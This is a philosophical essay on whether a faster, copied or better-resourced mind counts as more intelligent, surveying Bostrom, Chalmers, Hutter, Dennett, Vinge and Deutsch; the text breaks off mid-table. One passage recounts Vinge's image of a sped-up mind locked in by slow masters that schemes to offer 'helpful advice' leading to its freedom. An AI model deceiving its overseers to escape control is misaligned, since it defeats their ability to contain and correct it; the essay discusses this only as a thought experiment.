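# What counts as "more intelligent": speed, copies and added computing power

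## What does "more intelligent" compare?

In ordinary use, intelligence is a mental ability, or a family of them, that people credit to someone who reasons well, learns quickly or finds answers that others miss. Psychologists have measured it in humans for more than a century, and computer scientists have looked for definitions that also cover machines. Most of this work compares minds that differ in how they think. A narrower question is whether more speed, more copies or more computing resources (processor time, processors and memory, or "computing" for short) make a mind more intelligent if it still thinks in exactly the same way. The answer depends on what "more intelligent" compares, and writers on the subject disagree about that.

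### One mind, four changes

If a mind of ordinary human ability could run as a program on a computer, which is not possible today, it could be changed in four distinct ways. First, it could run a thousand times faster, getting through a year of thinking in just under nine hours but still making the same mistakes. Second, a thousand copies, all starting in the same state, could work separately. They would solve a thousand different problems in the time one copy takes to solve one, but if they all had the same problem and the same information, they would tend to produce the same answer. Third, the copies could exchange messages and divide a single problem among themselves. Fourth, the mind could think in a better way, at the same speed and without extra copies, so that it notices patterns it used to miss.

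A better way of thinking makes a mind more intelligent on almost any reading of the phrase. Speed, copies and added computing power are harder cases because they change the hardware but not the program, the method by which a system turns inputs into outputs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level artificial intelligence to superintelligence, describes how cleanly digital systems separate program from hardware. The same code runs on any sufficiently powerful computer, an operator can speed it up, slow it down or halt it, and a copy includes the system's memories as well as its code.

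Linking the copies is less clear-cut than the speed-up. Somebody has to decide which copy works on which part and how to merge a thousand partial answers. Those rules are a kind of program that the single mind never had. If the linked group does something remarkable, the rules may be part of the reason.

A second distinction is between capacity, which is what a system could do under stated conditions, and performance, which is what it achieves on a given task with given time and resources. A chess player with a fever performs worse but has presumably lost no capacity. The speed-up improves performance on any task with a deadline, but whether it improves capacity depends on which conditions are stated. If the original had no deadline and never died or forgot anything, it would reach all the same answers, taking a thousand times as long, but with a deadline of one day it would not. Chen (2026)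 observes in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that published definitions of intelligence divide along a similar line. Some require only that a subject possess an ability, whether or not it ever shows, while others consider only the outcome.

A made-up case shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose the original mind takes 1,000 hours to solve an easier problem and never solves a harder one, because its method does not lead to a solution. The sped-up mind solves the easier problem in one hour but never solves the harder one. The mind with the better method, running at ordinary speed, needs 10 hours for the easier problem and 80 for the harder one.

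With one hour each, the fast mind solves one of the two problems and the mind with the better method solves neither. With 200 hours each, the fast mind still solves only one, while the other solves both. If the test leaves out the harder problem, they tie at 200 hours. If the test includes both problems but also limits each mind to the computing that the original mind uses in 100 hours of thought, the fast mind uses up that budget in six minutes and solves neither, while the mind with the better method solves both.

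Written out, then, the comparison has more terms than the phrase suggests. Let S(A; T, t, r) be the share of the tasks in a range T that system A completes within time t on resources r. A ranks above B on those terms if

S(A; T, t, r) > S(B; T, t, r),

and the order can reverse when T, t or r changes.

The choice of task range alone can produce surprising rankings. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) averages performance over all possible problems and concludes that the AI of the time was already smarter than any human, which it admits is somewhat controversial. It argues that a person learns only a few domains and cannot acquire another person's skills wholesale, whereas a machine could in theory combine them all. This result seems more a reason to doubt the task range than a discovery about machines, since most possible problems interest nobody. Genewein and colleagues also use the average over all computable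 tasks as their theoretical reference point, but they allow for narrowing it to tasks of current and future human interest.

They also define their terms more fully than most. They say a superintelligence should at least reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The 2010 limit matters because better tools make people more capable, and a group with unlimited access to new technology could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer. The definition fixes the size of the human group, its time and its tools, but it doesn't limit the machine's computing power. A system could therefore pass by using a better method or a much bigger computer, and the test would not distinguish between the two.

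### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known classification of the ways a mind could be better. It defines a superintelligence by results, as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, and distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

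A machine can have one form of superintelligence without another. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), which proposes holding machines to human limits, warns that restricting hardware might not be enough, because a machine could think at human speed and still be superintelligent in quality.

These definitions correspond fairly well to the speed-up, the linked copies and the better method, but they use different standards of comparison. Bostrom compares the fast mind with one human being and the collective with the best existing system, which is a much higher standard. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, notes that he accepts governments as candidates for intelligent systems. Many governments employ far more than a thousand people, so a thousand linked minds of ordinary ability would hardly meet the standard for a collective. The definition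 of quality superintelligence also relies on the word "smarter", which itself needs explaining.

*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, offers a comparison with baking. A better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. The comparison is a good one, partly because it shows where the trouble lies. The owner of a bakery would pay for any of these improvements, while the judge at a baking competition would taste the cake and ignore the rest. Bostrom's scheme tells the kinds of improvement apart, and it applies the label "superintelligence" to all of them. It does not settle which of them is an improvement in intelligence. (He also argues that each form could eventually bring about the others, which is a claim about what they can achieve, given time.)

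An early review of the book, *machine learning futures 6* (2016), says a better definition of intelligence would have helped to resolve the book's arguments. The reviewer also finds it hard to separate individual from collective intelligence, believing that humans became intelligent as individuals because they had to model one another to plan together.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* objects that Bostrom never gives a definition that anyone could turn into a number. His account of how a machine might rapidly improve itself needs one, because it rests on the equation

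dI/dt = O/R.

Here, I stands for the system's intelligence, O ("optimization power") for the effort that goes into improving it, and R ("recalcitrance") for its resistance to improvement. A system that buys faster processors raises I if I includes speed, but not if I covers only the quality of the system's method.

### Choosing a definition

A dictionary doesn't help with this. The Cambridge Dictionary explains intelligence in terms of learning, understanding and reasoned judgment, but Chen replies that "understand" is as unclear as "intelligence". Specialists have produced a surplus of definitions, and the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 of them. In a survey that Chen cites, Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked researchers and engineers about nine definitions, and 56 per cent agreed with the most popular one. That definition, by Pei Wang, describes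 intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. It fits badly with the idea that extra computing power is extra intelligence, because extra computing power eases the shortage of resources under which the system is supposed to adapt.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same problem with the word "probability". In *Logical Foundations of Probability*, he described a method he called explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that is more useful in science. In his view, it "makes no good sense" to ask whether an explication is right or wrong. We can only ask whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival.

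Carnap judged a replacement for an old concept by four criteria. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most cases, though it can differ considerably, as when zoologists usefully stopped counting whales as fish. Its rules of use should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws. And it should be as simple as the other criteria permit. Carnap also ranked concepts by form. Sorting things into warm and cold is less useful to science than saying which is warmer, and that is generally less useful than giving a temperature. "More intelligent" is a concept of the middle kind, because it lets us rank two minds but not say how much they differ.

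Chen applies the four criteria to six families of definition, in search of one that would rank people and machines on the same scale.

- Intelligence is what IQ tests measure, which leaves out infants and anybody else who cannot sit the test.
- Intelligence is the ability to solve complex problems, although what counts as complex varies from one solver to the next.
- Intelligence is the ability to maximise reward, but outside rewards mean different things to different subjects and inner ones are hard to measure.
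- Intelligence is the ability to adapt and reach goals across many environments, a description that threatens to let in tardigrades, which survive freezing.
- Intelligence is efficiency in learning, as measured between subjects with equal prior knowledge and equal computing power, and on this view children would often outrank adults.
- Intelligence is the ability to predict, in which case a weather-forecasting system has some.

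These families of definitions give different answers about whether speeding up a mind makes it more intelligent. It does if intelligence is success at complex problems within a time limit, but it cannot if intelligence is learning efficiency with computing power held equal, because holding computing power equal removes the advantage of the speed-up.

Chen imagines an ordinary person inside a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision. The person in the robot outperforms the same person without it, but the two seem equally intelligent because the same person is in control. Chen counts this against defining intelligence as problem-solving. Someone who denies that a faster mind is more intelligent could argue similarly that a faster processor is just more equipment. But the analogy may fail, because the robot speeds up the limbs while the processor speeds up the thinking, and whether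 faster thinking counts as greater intelligence is the question in dispute.

Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction. Chen holds that quicker reactions let a subject gain more from equally accurate predictions, so this definition gives some credit for speed, even though Chen refuses to credit the robot. Chen's ratings are judgments, not measurements, and the winning definition is Chen's own. Carnap's criteria make it easier to see what each definition gives up, but someone who weighs those losses differently can still choose another definition.

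Carnap's work on probability suggests another solution. He concluded that people used "probability" for two concepts, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" might likewise refer to two concepts, how good a method is and how much a system gets done with it. Chen would rather avoid such a split, and wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing for two machines as for two people.

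### When the dispute is only about a word

If there are two concepts, some of the disagreement may be merely verbal. *Verbal disputes*, a teaching page from the University of Hong Kong, gives the example of two teachers arguing over who is the best student. One means the student with the highest average grade and the other means the student with the most A grades, so both can be right, and no further fact about the students would settle the argument. Carnap thought many of the great philosophical disputes, including the mind–body problem, were like this. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, shares Carnap's wish to clear away the verbal disputes but thinks more of the great ones are substantive than Carnap did.

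Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. Suppose two people who disagree about whether the sped-up mind is more intelligent can no longer use "intelligent" or a synonym. If they agree on which tasks it would complete, under every time limit and computing budget, and on what follows from that, they have probably been arguing about a word. Even then, Chalmers allows in *Verbal Disputes* that there may be a serious practical question about what a term ought to cover. For example, a school that reserves its places for the most intelligent applicants has to decide whether quick answers count, because that affects who gets in.

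The dispute is substantive if the two people expect different achievements. One may believe that a fast enough ordinary mind would eventually find every proof that a better mind finds, while the other denies it. They may also disagree about whether linked copies would solve problems that no copy could solve alone. *Superintelligence 5* predicts, for example, that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster than one. Timing the searches would test this prediction without requiring a definition of intelligence.

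## Is a faster mind a more intelligent one?

The simplest case is a mind that gives exactly the same answers as before, only sooner. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) examines the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which machines more intelligent than people design machines more intelligent still, and so on. Chalmers assumes, without arguing for it, that intelligence and speed are "conceptually independent", so that a gain in speed with no other relevant change is not a gain in intelligence.

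### What Chalmers's assumption does

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++.

Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as greater intelligence. If he did, the step from AI to AI+ would be almost trivial, because somebody could emulate an ordinary brain on a computer, wait for a faster computer, and call the result more intelligent than any human. He says that brain emulation on its own is not clearly a path to AI+, because beyond a certain point a better emulation of a brain isn't a more intelligent one. Emulated brains on fast hardware might discover some other path much sooner than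 we would, but they would still have to discover it. In his argument, speed supports only the claim that later steps would come soon, since each takes less time if AI+ systems run on much faster hardware than ours.

The assumption also lets him keep two quantities apart. Besides the intelligence explosion he describes a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers themselves run on the processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the total is

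2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Chalmers then supposes that each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, which take just under four years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent (on whatever scale gives "10 per cent" a meaning). Mathematically, an infinite number of generations fits into the four years, though Chalmers expects the laws of physics to prevent this. Someone who counts speed as part of intelligence cannot describe the case this way, because doubling the speed would already increase intelligence.

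This assumption is useful, but it may not be true. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a response to Chalmers, Hutter (2012) observes that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and that dogs are more than faster worms. Speeding up a dog's mind, as the writer Vernor Vinge imagined, presumably wouldn't make it as intelligent as a person. Hutter also considers a world that consists only of games of noughts and crosses. A player with a perfect strategy cannot play any better, so a speed explosion in that world would not bring an intelligence explosion.

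These examples are good evidence that there is more to intelligence than speed. They don't establish that speed is no part of it, which is the stronger thing that Chalmers assumes. (Nor does it settle the matter the other way if people with quick reactions tend to do well on intelligence tests, since they may differ from other people in more than speed.)

Another of Chalmers's stipulations is hard to reconcile with this one. He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, to set aside the worry that an emulated brain might have no real mind. But the time a system takes to answer is part of its behaviour. A machine that replies to "fire!" after a week does not behave like one that replies at once, even if both use the same words. To keep both stipulations, he has to make the further choice to compare only what systems answer and ignore how long they take.

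Chalmers later loosened his position. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to commentators, imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a simulation of those people would need to run at about 158 million times normal speed, leaving aside the physical experiments. Chalmers thinks such a being would be many levels beyond us, at least as far as a human is beyond a dog. On his original assumption, speed could not account for any of that difference. He agrees with Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and suggests distinguishing improvements in speed from improvements in method as well as we can, then stipulating which ones count as "intelligence". That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it means that whether speed and intelligence are independent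 depends on how we choose to define "intelligence".

### Faster than what?

Hutter's own analysis starts from the fact that a mind's environment has its own pace. If a mind completes *a* steps of thought per second while *e* events that matter to it happen per second, it has *a*/*e* steps of thought for each event. A speed-up by a factor of *k* can apply to the mind, the environment or both.

If an agent and its environment both run *k* times faster, the ratio of their speeds is *ka*/*ke*, which is still *a*/*e*. Hutter imagines a virtual world whose operators use extra computing power to speed up everything in it, including the inhabitants. The inhabitants would notice nothing, because their thoughts would speed up as much as their clocks. They could detect the change only if they could see the outside world, where people would now appear "slower (but not dumber)". If the speedup itself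 grew quickly enough, the inhabitants would live through an infinite amount of their own time in a finite amount of outside time, and the outside world would seem to them to slow to a halt.

Chalmers replies that a real speed-up would probably be uneven, so the inhabitants could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up. He is probably right, but an inhabitant who notices the difference learns something about the computer without getting better at reasoning. Inside the accelerated world, every problem still takes as many days of work as it did before, and no one can solve the problems that no one could solve before. An outsider might see a century of science go by in an afternoon, but a slowed-down recording of it would show people of ordinary ability.

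If only the environment speeds up, the mind has *a*/*ke* steps for each event, exactly as if it had slowed down. Hutter does not think this necessarily makes it dumber, because more information reaches it between actions. He compares it to working with very slow colleagues. If they sped up, you would get more done, even though to you this is the same as slowing down yourself. The benefit should have a limit, since a mind with limited computing power can only take in so much information.

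If only the mind speeds up, it has *ka*/*e* steps for each event. It can reflect for longer on everything it observes, which should lead to better decisions, but it gets less information for each step of thought. At a speed-up of a million the imbalance is extreme. A thousand years of thought takes

1,000 years ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.001 years ≈ 8.8 hours,

or just under nine hours. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a forum post, arrives at a speed-up of this size by supposing brain-like circuits that need about a thousand clock cycles for a thought and run at billions of cycles per second. Such a mind would live through a year every thirty seconds or so, and the post compares its view of a person walking to work with our view of grass growing. A half-hour walk would last 57 years by the mind's own reckoning. A laboratory test that takes an hour would keep it waiting for 114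 years.

A faster mind might not use its extra time well. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a researcher working alone in a chamber where time runs faster than outside. If the researcher's hard drive fails, there may be no replacement. Nobody is there to question the work, so a small but fatal mistake can waste a month or a year, and the researcher may reinvent something standard in another field. A thousand years of solitary thought could therefore produce much less than a thousand years of ordinary research.

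Hutter's verdicts also depend on which clock measures the results:

| Clock | Both faster | Only the environment faster | Only the mind faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Same decisions, sooner | Better-informed decisions | Better-reasoned decisions |
| The mind's own time | No change | Better informed, less reasoned | Better reasoned, less informed |
| The environment's time | No change | Less intelligent decisions | More intelligent decisions |

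A faster mind makes better decisions only if it uses its speed to think more before each action. If it stops thinking at the same point as before, it makes the same decisions sooner. It may decide better if it keeps thinking until the old deadline and its program can use the extra steps, but then its answers have changed, so this is no longer a pure case of added speed.

Hutter asks whether, if two programs have the same input-output behaviour, the faster one is more intelligent. He leaves the question open, but points out that anyone who denies that faster hardware adds intelligence could say the same of a more efficient program that computes the same function. The second claim is harder to accept, because people usually get credit for finding a quicker way to an answer. Perhaps the credit belongs to whoever finds the shortcut, and a program that merely follows it deserves no more credit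 than a pupil who has memorised it.

### A mind too slow for its world

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives speed a much larger role. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) replies to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following written rules. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, but Dennett thinks the right program could be, provided it runs fast enough.

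Dennett begins with a brain in a two-dimensional world. Its wires cannot pass over one another, so signals have to take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. Such a brain could in principle have all the connections of ours, but it would be slower. Dennett says speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is changing around it in time to look after itself is "not practically intelligent", however complex it is.

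Dennett thinks relative speed is what matters. In a universe where important events unfolded a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, but it would be helpless in ours. He also imagines two machines running the same program, one of them made of beer cans and string and about a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast machine can guide a body through the world. He thinks we may for that reason call only the fast one a mind. He doesn't think anything mysterious happens above a critical speed, since slowing down the world, if that made sense, would work just as well as speeding up the machine.

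This is a strong argument that a mind can be too slow, but a much weaker one that faster is always more intelligent, since Dennett requires only that a system be fast enough to deal with its surroundings. An ordinary person is already fast enough for most purposes, so on this account running that person a million times faster would not make them more intelligent unless their surroundings sped up too. The surroundings might speed up if they include other minds, but then a person could become less intelligent, in Dennett's practical sense, just because the neighbours had become faster. It is strange to call this a loss of intelligence rather than a loss of the ability to compete.

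Dennett also makes a concession that limits what he can claim. He says that if computers turned out to be too slow to act intelligently in our world, this would matter little to AI as a science, and researchers could still claim to have uncovered "the essence of mentality". A critic could object that speed is then not part of that essence. Dennett could reply that a program can explain minds without being one, just as a slow simulation of a hurricane may explain hurricanes without producing any wind. But the comparison only helps him if thinking, like wind, has to act on its surroundings at the right pace, and a defender of slow minds would deny that.

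### Slow or incapable?

Suppose two doctors read the same patient's file, reason through the same steps and reach the same correct diagnosis, but one takes ten minutes and the other takes ten years. If the disease is curable but kills within a day, only the first doctor finishes in time to save the patient.

A doctor who solves a case in ten minutes is about 526,000 times faster than one who takes ten years. If the disease progressed 526,000 times more slowly, the slow doctor would save the patient too. For a disease that takes twenty years to do any harm, the two doctors are already equally useful. A hospital should clearly hire the fast doctor, but it is much less clear that the fast doctor understands the case any better.

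The relation between them is easy to write down, with S again standing for the share of problems solved within time *t*. If one mind is a copy of another running *k* times faster, and neither needs any news from outside while it works, then

S_fast(*t*) = S_slow(*kt*).

By any deadline, the fast mind has solved at least as many problems as the slow one, and the two are equal once the slow one has had time to solve everything it can. People disagree about whether the fast mind is more intelligent because some compare the two at deadlines where the fast one is ahead, and others compare them once they are equal.

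The best reply to Dennett is that slowness can stop a capacity from showing without removing it. In a footnote, Chalmers explains a capacity as something a person will exercise if sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. The slow doctor will reach the diagnosis if the patient can wait, but a doctor who has never learned to recognise the disease won't reach it without more training, however long the patient waits. Calling both doctors equally unintelligent because their patients would have died ignores this difference.

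Chalmers concedes a weak point in this reply in the same footnote. The line between circumstances that hide a capacity and circumstances that mean it was never there is blurry, and he says that limits on resources could fall on either side. Allowing a doctor twice the usual time seems fair, but half a million times the usual time is hard to count as favourable circumstances, because nobody with the disease could live long enough to benefit.

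Some abilities also have a built-in time limit. A person who takes an hour to cover 100 metres can't sprint. Driving in traffic and holding a conversation also require a certain speed, but working out what is wrong with a patient from their file does not. Most of Dennett's examples are abilities with a time limit, such as guiding a body through the world. He also draws a comparison with missile defence, where interception software running a thousand times too slowly would hit nothing. He is right that a slow system can't do these jobs, but it doesn't follow that a slow reasoner is a poor reasoner.

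The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to Dennett on similar grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he holds that even extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The entry adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would apparently show nothing about our own ability to understand the languages we speak. Maudlin and Dennett could both be right, since Maudlin is talking about thinking and Dennett about practical intelligence.

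A doctor who needs ten years still seems a bit dim, but the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose view the encyclopedia also describes, distrusts such intuitions. Someone who waves a magnet by hand sees no light, because the waves are too slow for the eye, and might wrongly conclude that fast waves aren't light either. Pinker thinks Searle's room misleads people in the same way, by slowing computation down until it no longer looks like understanding.

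Some experiments suggest that speed affects these judgments. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, by Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, reports four studies in which people more readily saw mental states in humans, animals, robots and animations that moved at about the natural human speed than in ones that moved faster or slower. The studies tested speed of movement, not speed of thought, and the effect may not be specific to minds. *Timescale Halo*, by Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, showed people videos of walkers and concluded that those moving at an average speed make a better impression in general. If these intuitions were a reliable guide, though, they would count against fast minds as well as slow ones, and a person running at a million times normal speed would seem to have less of a mind than the same person at an ordinary pace.

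## Can unlimited time make up for limited ability?

A slow doctor can still reach a diagnosis, even if it takes ten years. It is less clear whether unlimited time would help a mind whose usual way of thinking never leads to the answer. Such a mind might eventually find the answer, or it might keep failing forever.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished speed from ability. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls a mind of human ability that runs very fast "weak superhumanity". Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he says, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Ten years of scheming would take just over five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge also guesses that such a mind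 would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would seem like 57,000 years to the prisoner.

Vinge uses "strong superhumanity" to mean more than a faster human mind. He finds it hard to say what it would be like, so he illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog with a vastly sped-up mind would gain even one human-like insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". He evidently doubts it, though he adds that the result might be different if somebody "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind first. He later said much the same of people in an email discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He wrote that emulated humans on faster hardware would look superhuman from outside but "would not become much greater within themselves", and that even immortality would leave them within the limits of their original design.

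A simple argument suggests he is right about the dog, at least if it is shut in with nothing new to learn. A mind with a fixed amount of memory can be in only a finite number of states. If each state determines the next, the mind must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same sequence from then on. A device with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 states, so it starts repeating itself after 1,024 steps at most. The limit for a dog's brain would be vastly larger, but still finite. After that point, more time is useless without more memory or new information from outside.

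### Twenty poodles

There is an argument that the dog could do anything if it did get extra memory. In *Genius dogs*, a message to an email list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it were sped up enough, and whether a dog's brain would. His answer relies on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's model of computation, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, following a fixed table of simple rules. A *universal* Turing machine can execute any program written on its tape.

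1. A person of normal intelligence can follow simple rules, and so can act as a universal Turing machine if they have enough scrap paper, time and patience.
2. A Turing machine can compute whatever a brain does, and whatever a finite superintelligence does. (Bostrom assumes that the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues otherwise about brains, is wrong.)
3. Some program therefore does what a superintelligence does, and the person could work through it by hand.
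4. If the person were sped up enough, the results would arrive as quickly as the superintelligence's own.

Bostrom suspected that the program might be short enough for a person to memorise. Even if it isn't, he thought dogs could carry it out with the instructions written on the tape. In his proposal, a trainer spends a few months teaching twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, which is all that a step of a Turing machine requires. Engineers then copy the poodles' brains into an enormous computer, where the virtual dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape. Dogs get bored and make mistakes, but not all at the same moment, so the majority's choice is the output at each step. Any poodle that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The program could be a general recipe for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

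Adding poodles to the vote would make the system more reliable, though it wouldn't make any of the dogs cleverer. If each poodle erred on one step in ten, independently of the others, a vote of twenty would be tied or wrong about once in 140,000 steps, which is far too often for simulating a brain. With a hundred poodles, this would happen less than once in 10²³ steps.

### Whose intelligence is it?

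Replies came within hours, including one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for his warnings about AI. Yudkowsky (1997) said that a sped-up brain is a superintelligence if intelligence means the number of calculations per second, but not if it means what he called "smartness". He also disagreed with Bostrom about what the intelligence belonged to. He thought the program would be superintelligent, whether a human, a dog or a computer carried out its steps.

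The programmer Hal Finney (1997) objected that Bostrom had assumed the difficult part by supposing that a superintelligent program already exists. Such a program, he pointed out, would run much better on an ordinary computer than on a pack of dogs, and the interesting question is how hard it would be to write. He added that fast dogs running the program could create a superintelligence without being one themselves.

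Changing one part of the system at a time is a good test of these replies. If a computer chip replaces the poodles, the output stays the same. If the poodles stay but run a program for noughts and crosses, they can play only that, even though they are just as fast and well trained. The system's genius therefore depends on the program rather than the dogs. But a program on an idle tape solves nothing, so it seems more accurate to credit the whole running system than the program alone. The electric shocks are further evidence against crediting the dogs, because the system works best when no dog contributes an idea of its own.

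Bostrom accepted most of this. In his reply the next day (1997), he agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent and called his original message "rather silly". Anders Sandberg, another contributor, compared the dogs to neurons, which are not intelligent either. Sandberg (1997) also distinguished the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given period. Speeding up a mind increases only the second, he wrote, and an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia.

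This closely resembles the debate over Searle's Chinese Room. The "systems reply" to Searle is that the man in the room is only part of a larger system, which does understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules, do the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. The poodles raise an easier question, because someone can doubt that the system understands anything and still agree that the poodles don't become geniuses by operating it.

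Finney mainly wanted to know whether a person sped up a million-fold would become a superintelligence "simply in terms of applying his own native reasoning powers". He had argued in an earlier debate that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought. He suggested an experiment in which an average person gets unlimited time on the hardest puzzles from Mensa, the high-IQ society, though he worried about cheating. Bostrom answered that the sped-up person would be a superintelligence if somebody had first taught them a universal intelligence algorithm and they had enough motivation, leaving aside the likelihood of going mad.

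People can become more capable by learning methods from others, so relying on a new algorithm rather than native reasoning need not count against them. Someone who learns long multiplication gets better at arithmetic, and we credit the person for that. The important difference seems to be whether they can understand and use the result. Someone who multiplies two numbers knows what the product means and can use it to work out the cost of a carpet. A poodle that helps to write a proof sees only coloured lights and doesn't understand the proof. A person who spent a million years working through the steps of a superintelligent program would probably be in the same position as the poodle, unless the program's output included an explanation they could follow.

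### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that people could always follow the explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), which the forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees suggests that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

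Deutsch replies that if "capacity" means speed and memory, people can make up the shortage with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If it means something else that no tool could supply, Rees is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He concludes that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can, and that other minds could therefore surpass us only in speed and memory.

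In an interview, *David Deutsch* (Patel), Deutsch argues that brains can run any program, within limits of speed and memory, and that people could raise those limits by adopting whatever technology the faster mind uses. Even if the other mind had a special organ for mathematical insight, he says, that organ could only be another computer, and an artificial device could do its job. He grants that some problems would still take longer than the age of the universe. He even thinks an ape could in principle have a human intellect, although someone would have to make intricate changes to its neurons. He and Vinge therefore more or less agree that Vinge's dog would need its brain rewired, and that running it faster would not be enough.

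The simplest objection is that people are not really universal computers. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a summary of the case against Deutsch, makes this objection, pointing out that computers that can all run the same programs in theory still differ greatly in practice because their speed and memory are limited. This is true, but it is a weak objection to Deutsch, who already allows for differences in speed and memory. It works better against anyone who concludes from his theory that all people are equally intelligent.

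A better objection is that someone can compute a result without understanding it. One commenter on the forum post says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably calculate A(5,5), a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the number is far too long to write out. He would follow every rule correctly and still have no useful grasp of the result. Another commenter imagines teaching Boolean logic to his childhood self. The child could learn to perform every operation, but wouldn't know what any of it was for and couldn't work it out again if he forgot it.

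Deutsch's defenders reply that he never equates explaining with computing. That seems to be a fair reading, but it leaves his conclusion with less support. The proof that one simple machine can imitate any other is about computing. If explaining is something more, he needs a separate reason to think human explanation has no limits, and the comparison with the supernatural doesn't provide one. Quantum theory is explicable even though chimpanzees can't understand it, and something could likewise be beyond us but clear to somebody else.

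Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees are not explainers, and that there is just one threshold, which people have crossed. Patel challenges this with the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle to open the door, having never seen another cat do so. If the cat has a limited form of creativity, then perhaps ours is limited too, at some higher level. Deutsch attributes the cat's success to a very sophisticated inherited program that involves no creativity. He may be right about cats, but in the book he says that other levels are conceivable and that he only "tentatively" assumes there are none.

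Differences between people also pose a problem for Deutsch. Patel says that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. He adds that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch attributes the low literacy scores to "software" (roughly, acquired knowledge and habits of thought) and compares these people to someone who could learn Mandarin but will never want to enough. He suggests that the twins' scores may be similar because parents respond to some trait that researchers haven't identified. Patel replies, more convincingly, that it would be odd for adoptive parents in different families to easily notice a trait that researchers can't find.

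Deutsch also allows that software can be genetic, though he denies that this makes it unchangeable. This concession is important because if two people differ in their software, they differ in something other than speed and memory, and the one with the worse software can't remove the difference by thinking for longer in the same way. According to Deutsch's theory, that person may be able to acquire better software, but the theory gives no reason to expect that more time alone will be enough.

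### How much a million-fold speed-up buys

So far "enough time" has meant any amount at all. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argues that this hides the most important question. His field studies how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size of the problem, *n*, which might be the number of digits in a number or the number of symbols in a proof. He says that whether a calculation takes 10 seconds or 20 is of no interest to philosophers, but that some gaps are so large that they amount to differences in kind, such as the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

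Suppose a mind has time for a trillion steps and then becomes a million times faster. The benefit depends on its method:

| Steps needed for a problem of size *n* | Largest *n* before | Largest *n* after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
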